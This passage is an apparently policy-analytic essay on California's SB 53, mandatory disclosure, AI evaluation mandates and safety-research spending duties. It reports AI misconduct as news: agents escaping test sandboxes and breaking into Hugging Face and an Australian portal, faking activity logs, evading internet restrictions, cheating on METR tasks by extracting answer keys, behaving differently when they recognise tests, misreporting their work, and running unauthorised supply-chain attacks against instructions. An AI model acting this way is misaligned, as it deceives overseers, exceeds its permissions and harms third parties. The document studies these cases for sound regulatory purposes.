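If each promised test has an independent 5% chance of going wrong in a way that breaches the framework, a company that promises ten tests will commit at least one breach in about 40% of its releases (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and a company that promises two will do so in about 10%. Vague wording lowers the second figure further, because a court would struggle to say what the company had failed to do. A's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise two tests and keep running the other eight without mentioning them. The amount of testing would then stay the same, but the state could no longer enforce most of it.

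This pressure may be weak because the fine is small. If A released four models a year, committed one breach with each and was always caught, it would owe at most $4 million, less than 1% of the $500 million in revenue that brings a developer under the law. A might accept that risk in return for a framework that impresses customers. But if the fine is too small to make A promise less, it is also too small to make A run the tenth test when doing so would delay a valuable release.

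If Company B sells a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires it to evaluate the model, whatever it has promised in its Californian framework. This makes the effect of SB 53 hard to isolate, since a company in San Francisco may be testing its models mainly to comply with EU law.

### Frameworks since January 2026

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 existed, so the fact that large developers have them now is weak evidence that the law works. Changes in what those developers promise would be better evidence of whether it does.

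In December 2025, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* announced a framework for SB 53 separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. A company with two documents can put its bolder promises in the one it isn't legally required to follow, although the law still prohibits it from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

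KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. We would expect this kind of retreat from the example of Companies A and B, but we would also expect it from commercial competition, which is the reason Anthropic gave.

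Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had tried to add audits, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark isn't evidence that companies were breaking the law, but if the chair of the responsible committee couldn't tell, customers and investors probably couldn't either, and the case for disclosure depends on their reactions.

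### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

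OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It had no definitive test for autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own staff's judgment to conclude that the model lacked it.

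The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December there was no publicly known finding, fine or settlement over the release.

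OpenAI did test this model, so the case is about what a company must do after a worrying result. Publication helped because it let an outside group check the release against the company's promise within days. The law also turned an argument about corporate hypocrisy into a legal question. But if OpenAI's reading is right, a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour in the document it releases with the model. OpenAI's competitors have a reason to make their own frameworks vaguer if the Midas Project is right. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

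### Incident reports and the Attorney General's lawsuit

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

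KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the exclusion in the signed law is narrower. It covers only incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if the evaluation was designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and METR found that some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could therefore have argued that the incident was reportable, but it would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other kinds of reportable incident mostly require death or injury, and nobody had been hurt. An office spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

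The public learned about the attack without SB 53. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did so five days later. The research groups METR and Redwood Research then investigated with OpenAI's permission. Their investigation covered only the 18 days up to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

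Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state, not the public. The state must publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, so outsiders don't yet know how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was setting up an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

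The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and failed to follow its internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

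The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The suit also asks for an order to make testing safer and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. These could cost OpenAI much more.

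According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, even investigators with subpoena power could not get the details ten months after SB 53 took effect.

Private groups have also used the older consumer law, because SB 53 doesn't let them sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants.

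OpenAI now thinks SB 53 is too weak. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security. This specific duty would apply regardless of what a developer had promised in its framework.

### The delay in reporting the Medicare breach

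A published framework can reveal little about a particular failure, as the incident widely known as the Medicare breach shows. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's health statistics portal, and OpenAI took at least 75 days to inform the Australian government. Press coverage followed on 23 September.

During the summer, an Australian official could have read OpenAI's framework and learned how the company said it controlled its models. The official would not have learned from it, or from OpenAI's reports on individual models, that an agent was in the portal. SB 53's incident rule did not cover the break-in, because it caused no injury or catastrophic harm. Even if the rule had covered it, OpenAI would have had to tell California, which would have had no duty to tell the Australian government.

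A wider definition of an incident would only partly solve this. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that hardly monitors its agents may not have to report anything for a long time. In the Hugging Face case, according to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The law would therefore also have to require companies to look for incidents. A duty to publish test results has the same problem, because a company can only publish the results of tests it has run.

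Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. In September, OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". California could enforce that commitment if OpenAI added it to its SB 53 framework.

### Restaurants, factories and water companies

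Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles is a well-known success for mandatory disclosure. In 1998 the county made restaurants display the letter grade from their health inspection in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Inspection scores also rose.

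Later research undercut the finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more data and found that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. It also found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which drew on more than 700,000 inspections, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a good score in New York poorly predicted how clean a restaurant would be later.

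Toxic chemical reporting provides better evidence for disclosure. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

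But other pollution laws became stricter in the same years, so publication can't account for the whole decline. Factories also report their own figures, which they can estimate without taking new measurements. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the inventory with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show the large reductions that factories had reported.

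The effect of disclosure is easier to isolate for drinking water, because only the larger American utilities had to mail annual quality reports to their customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

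Under all three rules, unlike under SB 53, the law decided what companies or inspectors had to measure. Inspectors visited the restaurants, the law already made utilities test their water, and the government chose the chemicals that factories had to count. These studies mostly measure what publicity adds when measurement is already required. They are much weaker evidence that publicity will make a company start measuring something.

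State laws that require factories to write plans for reducing pollution are a closer match. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared about 31,000 factories across the country after 14 states had adopted such laws. Factories under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to take preventive steps. This is encouraging for SB 53 because the factories, like AI developers under that law, decided what to put in their own plans. However, the factories also had to report their releases in pounds of named chemicals, so outsiders could at least roughly check whether a plan was working.

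Disclosure can backfire if companies can choose what is measured. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons became more selective about whom they operated on, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. An AI developer that must publish its results but can choose its tests has a similar reason to pick easy ones.

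### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the best-known general attack on such laws, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. The last stage usually fails because people face far too many disclosures and have little wish to read them. For example, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

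This part of the critique applies only partly to frontier AI, because it mainly concerns ordinary people who face an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation. Safety frameworks have expert readers, and the speed of the Midas Project's complaint suggests that at least some of them read closely. But these experts buy few of the products, and most buyers probably don't read the frameworks. The Midas Project could embarrass OpenAI, but it couldn't put pressure on the company by cancelling orders.

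Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure laws appeal to legislators because they seem cheap and hardly anyone opposes them, so legislators may pass them in place of rules that would work better. People who think AI safety law has been diluted make much the same complaint about California.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

| What helped in other fields | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
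|---|---|
| A fixed measure, such as pounds of a chemical | Each developer chooses its tests and summarizes the results |
| Results soon enough to correct a bad practice | Partly: break-ins occur often, but catastrophes are too rare |
| Readers who can make a company pay | Experts read closely; effects on sales are unknown |
| An independent check, such as an air monitor | No routine check; whistleblowers, outside researchers and victims sometimes fill the gap |
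| A penalty large enough to matter | At most $1 million per violation, though other laws may add to it |

California can improve some of these conditions without requiring companies to test. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors, which favours SB 53's approach, concludes that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report treats questions such as how detailed frameworks should be as still open, so the state may be able to demand more from Company B under the existing law.

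California could also borrow from the toxic chemicals inventory by listing a dozen tests and requiring every large developer to state, for each new model, whether it ran each one and what it found. Company B could still lawfully run none of them, but it would have to publish twelve noes, while Company A would publish nine or ten yeses. This would make companies comparable and would probably shame some of them into testing. It would not help with a company whose customers don't care, or with one that runs a listed test badly and reports a reassuring result.

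## Whether model evaluations are good enough to require by law

A state that lists a dozen tests and asks companies which ones they ran assumes that the tests measure something. Supporters of disclosure think the science is too young for a law to require companies to run them. Supporters of mandates reply that the tests are good enough for the most serious risks, because missing a model that can help make a biological weapon would be far worse than running an unnecessary test. But the two sides are often arguing about different laws, since testing mandates can require very different things.

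### Three kinds of testing mandate

A statute could require a developer to run some test, to run a named test, or to keep a result below a limit. The clauses in this table are invented.

| Mandate | Example | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Some test | "The developer shall assess whether the model could help a person make a biological weapon." | A competent test tells the developer more than no test |
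| A named test | "The developer shall run the Safety Office's biology test and report the score." | This test is at least as good as the alternatives, and different laboratories get similar scores from it |
| A limit | "The developer shall not release a model that scores above 40." | The score predicts what the model will do after release, well enough to decide whether people may have it |

If the law requires testing but lets developers choose the test, a bad test does limited damage because a developer can switch to a better one. If the law names a bad test, every company has to run it. If the law also sets a limit on the results, which products reach the public depends on a bad test.

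Legislatures have mostly avoided the stricter kinds of evaluation requirement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, imposed an evaluation requirement on the model's developer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defends the EU's reluctance to specify a test, arguing that evaluation changes too quickly for detailed rules to last.

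It is hard for a legislature to choose which evaluation to require. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an article in *Science*, argues that an evaluation is necessary only if no equally effective one imposes a lower burden. But no single measure ranks evaluations by how much they reveal, partly because the results depend on choices such as how testers sample the model's answers. A legislature that requires one specific evaluation is therefore making a comparison that researchers can't yet make properly.

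A legal testing requirement would also have to specify what the testers can see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying the auditor's access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing resources. Extra queries and computing helped more than internal access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive, however, in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both experiments used small models the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. Still, a clause that names a test without specifying access could produce a good audit of one property and a nearly useless audit of another.

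### What experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the best statement of common ground. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky the model will be afterwards.

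It gives three main reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure. A model can find shortcuts through a multiple-choice exam, for example. A model can also score well and still behave badly in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Finally, testers can't anticipate every failure. Researchers in another study got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The experts add that a red team's failure to find a danger doesn't show that the danger is small.

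None of this is a case against testing. The same experts report that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations. The experts make no policy recommendations, so both supporters and opponents of mandatory testing can cite them.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes a similar view of tests for AI agents, which act with little supervision. It accepts that the tests provide "directional signal" but objects to the precision researchers claim for them. It also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The UK's AI Security Institute does test models for self-replication, but legislators would not find a standard benchmark for loss of control to write into law.

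### Three readings for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

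GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
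|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. It had measured an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more successfully, with a best estimate of 162 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

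Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual method and fail under the other two. The legislature could write the usual method into the statute, but then a model that cheated more would get a lower score and look safer. Counting cheating as success would instead raise that model's score, because it treats finding the answer key as skill at programming. The test is supposed to measure programming skill, although finding answer keys is arguably a dangerous skill too.

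METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. A duty to run some test and explain the findings would have provided most of this exercise's value, whereas a limit would have depended on its least reliable part.

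The evaluation raised another problem for numerical limits on misbehaviour, under which a lower score always counts as better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so obvious, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably detect worse behaviour too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

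### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from developers' own publications. During a test of web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark from the style of its questions, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also found signs in its models' internal activity that they recognised an evaluation in about 26% of problems on a software benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested.

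Vishwarupe and colleagues focus on a measurable quantity, the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. They don't claim that models are aware in any philosophical sense. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and passes because the limit is 10%. If the difference is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, two and a half times the limit.

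Running the same test more often wouldn't reveal whether a model behaves differently in ordinary use, because a larger sample only measures its behaviour in tests more precisely. Testers would have to run matching tasks under conditions that resemble ordinary use and compare the results.

A bad test result is stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. But if the model recognised the test, good behaviour is weaker evidence that it rarely behaves badly, and its rate of bad behaviour outside the test may be above a limit even if the measured rate was below it.

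It's less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed findings, including work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing open-weight models' remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on their answers. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation and in 39% of the others. This gap doesn't show that recognition made the model safer, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test, then that the test probably called for doing the job, and it went ahead and did it.

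Even a small effect matters more when the law sets a limit than when it only requires developers to run some test. It also matters when the law names a specific test, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a test they know in advance. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend changing the test methods regularly.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Evaluations can also cause harm, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the agents which reached Hugging Face were still trying to complete their assignment.

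A test that leaks onto the internet is also a poor measurement, because the testers no longer know what obstacles the model faced or what help it found. Outsiders have learned only a limited amount from these failures. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

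A mandate to test hacking ability would probably increase the number of such tests, especially at companies with little experience running them. This is a good reason to regulate how testers contain a model, but a weaker reason to leave testing voluntary, because the tests that went wrong in 2026 were voluntary in the United States and the leading companies would have run them anyway.

Containment is also easier to write into law than a limit on how dangerous a model can be. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. A rule could require an automatic stop within minutes of such an alert, and checking whether the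 run stopped would not require settling how dangerous the model is.

### Test results that changed a release

Flawed tests have already changed what companies release. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025) reported that three leading developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. The tests didn't prove that the models were dangerous, but the companies treated the unclear result as a reason for caution. A test can be much less conclusive and still justify caution than it would have to be to certify that a model is safe.

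GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, in some tests misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". It was an improvement in one respect, as it gave up less readily on difficult tasks, but Digital Trends reports that OpenAI found it hard to get persistence without overreach.

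OpenAI both set that bar and decided that the model had missed it. It was also under investigation over earlier incidents, so the test results may not have been its only reason. But the case suggests a limit based on comparison with the previous model, which would need less science than an absolute limit because nobody would have to know what rate of deception is tolerable. If a model did clearly worse than its predecessor on the same safety test, a law could forbid its release until the developer had explained and corrected the decline. Such a rule would be too lenient on a company whose previous model was already bad, and it would mislead if the new model were only better at recognising the test.

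The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the shelved model. It measured how often models in a simulation carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it continued after the testers told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

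The institute warned that it had run the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The result shows that Astra could carry out such an attack in a simulation and sometimes did so against instructions, but for these reasons the 29.2% does not predict what Astra does for customers. OpenAI released the model. A law that set a limit would have to specify whether it applied to the bare model or to the product with its safeguards. The bare model matters more if thieves could steal it or the developer publishes its weights, while the product matters more for an ordinary online service.

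The zero for GPT-5.5 also warrants caution, because it came from a smaller set of tests. In a hypothetical set of 30 runs, a model that attacked 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of never attacking (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The institute would have needed roughly 30,000 runs without an attack to be about as confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Enforcing a limit on a rare but catastrophic behaviour could therefore require a very large number of test runs, even if models never recognised that they were being tested.

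### How drug and aviation law began

American drug law required tests long before scientists had settled how to run them. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its manufacturer had made with a poisonous solvent and not tested for safety. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit safety tests before selling a new drug, using "all methods reasonably applicable". The British streptomycin trial, often regarded as the first modern randomised trial in medicine, came ten years later. In 1962 Congress began to require "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether drugs worked, but the Food and Drug Administration did not issue detailed criteria for them until 1970.

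The 1938 Act therefore began by requiring some test, but it also let officials keep a drug off the market even though the law set no numerical pass mark. This supports the case for a mandate before the science is mature. The comparison has limits, though. A simple animal test would have shown that the solvent was poisonous, but there is no equally simple test for whether a model will escape human control. A model, unlike a drug, may also act differently because it is being tested.

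Testing can change an AI model's behaviour, which can make the results falsely reassuring. A similar problem occurred in aviation. De Havilland's pressure tests suggested that the cabin of its Comet airliner would survive many thousands of flights, but two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 after roughly a thousand flights each. Investigators concluded that the company had earlier put the test section under extra pressure, which strengthened the metal and made it last longer than the cabins in service. Regulators later demanded better fatigue tests.

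Such industries now often have to meet numerical reliability standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that computer scientists can't yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

### Which mandates the evidence supports

The evidence supports requiring developers now to run some test for the gravest risks. METR's measurement failed, but it still revealed a high rate of cheating and led to a reasoned judgement about risk, neither of which a company would have had without testing. The law should also require the developer to record its method, the testers' access, how it scored cheating and any signs that the model recognised the test. Regulators need this record to tell a serious evaluation from a cursory one. SB 1047 included a similar requirement.

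Requiring a specific test by law is defensible in a few areas if an agency can replace the test quickly and developers still have to run their own. Cybersecurity is the best candidate because testers can see whether an attack worked, and the British institute has already compared three models this way. Biological tests rely more on substitutes for the dangerous task, so a required test is more likely to measure the wrong thing. It is too early to require a specific test for loss of control.

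The evidence supports treating a bad test result as a warning, because a dangerous ability that appears in a test is real even if the test is crude. It doesn't support a numerical limit that treats a passing score as proof of safety. A bad result need not lead to a permanent ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that if tests don't show a model to be acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. These requirements would sometimes delay a harmless product. They would also give developers a reason to test less rigorously, so someone else would have to run or repeat the tests that can trigger the requirements.

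A stricter limit could become reasonable for one behaviour at a time. Testers would need to show, over several generations of models, that the behaviour's rate in tests stayed close to its rate in ordinary use, and that separate laboratories got similar results.

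## Duties to spend on safety research

Some of the methods a strict testing duty would need don't exist yet. One response is a spending duty, which would require AI companies to put a set share of their resources into research on those methods. None of the laws described so far contains a spending duty. The idea began as an appeal by researchers, and OpenAI made a well-known promise of the same kind.

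### The call for a third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The 25 researchers who wrote it included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the article in May 2024.

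They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Larger models tend to be more capable, but they didn't expect more computing power alone to make models honest or their workings understandable. They thought those problems needed dedicated research, with funding "comparable" to what companies spent on capabilities. The article gives no calculation for why the share should be a third instead of a fifth or a half.

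It also doesn't propose making the third compulsory. It recommends other duties for developers, such as giving outside auditors access and proving that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

The third covers many research areas. Besides oversight and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), it includes evaluations, defences against misuse, reducing bias, and robustness, which means behaving predictably in new situations. A company that sells AI to hospitals or banks would pay for some of this anyway, because its customers want reliable products.

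### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

Because the pledge covered a fifth of OpenAI's computing power "to date", the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its total every year (both figures are invented). The pledged 20 units would be a fifth of the total at first, but only 1.25% of 1,600 units four years later. The pledge also left unclear whether the team would have all 20 units throughout or get them in instalments.

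The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing anonymous people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute this.

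In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". This differs from the original promise because it could cover work that may have nothing to do with controlling superintelligent systems, such as filters on ChatGPT's answers or tests before a product launch. OpenAI could therefore have missed its original target and met the later one, possibly without changing how it used its computing resources.

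### Senator Becker's bill

Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would make this kind of promise a legal duty, with public reporting and independent verification. It had very probably not been formally introduced by early December 2026. KALW's October report used both "to introduce" and "was introduced", but the legislative calendar supports "to introduce". The session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and lawmakers were due back on 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

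KALW doesn't give the percentage or define safety research, and it quotes no company, supporter or opponent. It therefore isn't yet clear whether the bill is strict. A leading developer might not have to change anything to meet a 2% quota with a broad definition, but a 30% quota with a narrow definition would probably force every developer to reorganise.

Becker announced the bill the same week he hosted a two-day forum with AI experts on what safety research companies were doing and what was missing. The politics looked favourable. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a package of AI bills as soon as the legislature returned, but her promise was not an endorsement of a spending quota. The duties that Baker Botts lists in Anthropic's draft federal bill don't include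 a quota either. The framework behind that draft uses research spending only to decide who is covered. A developer of very large models can fall under the rules by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Becker's bill could also conflict with one of Governor Newsom's recommendations. Wiblin reports that Newsom wants legal authority to cap the computing power a company devotes to having AIs do AI research. If a company used AI agents to run safety experiments, the work would count towards Becker's minimum but might also count against Newsom's cap. Exempting safety research from the cap would solve this, but it would give companies a second reason to label their research as safety research.

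### A percentage of what?

KALW describes the quota as a percentage of developers' "research", which could mean money, staff, projects or computing power. Which of these the quota is measured against can matter more than the percentage. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The other rows in this table apply possible quotas to those starting shares.

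| Quota for safety research | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gan's starting point) | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% of research computing, taken from capability research | 49.5% | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10% of all computing, taken from capability research | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| A third of research computing, taken from capability research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| A third of research computing, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% |

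A quota of 10% of research would change little at this laboratory, which already puts 5 of its 55 research units, or 9.1%, into safety. It would have to move only half a unit. A quota of 10% of all computing would double its safety work.

The last two rows differ because taking computing power from customers enlarges the research total, so safety research needs more computing power to reach a third of it. In Gan's baseline, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its computing power. Cutting capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 36.7% would therefore slow it by about 14% (√(36.7/50) ≈ 0.86). Taking the computing power from customers instead wouldn't slow capability research, but customers would lose more than two fifths of what they had.

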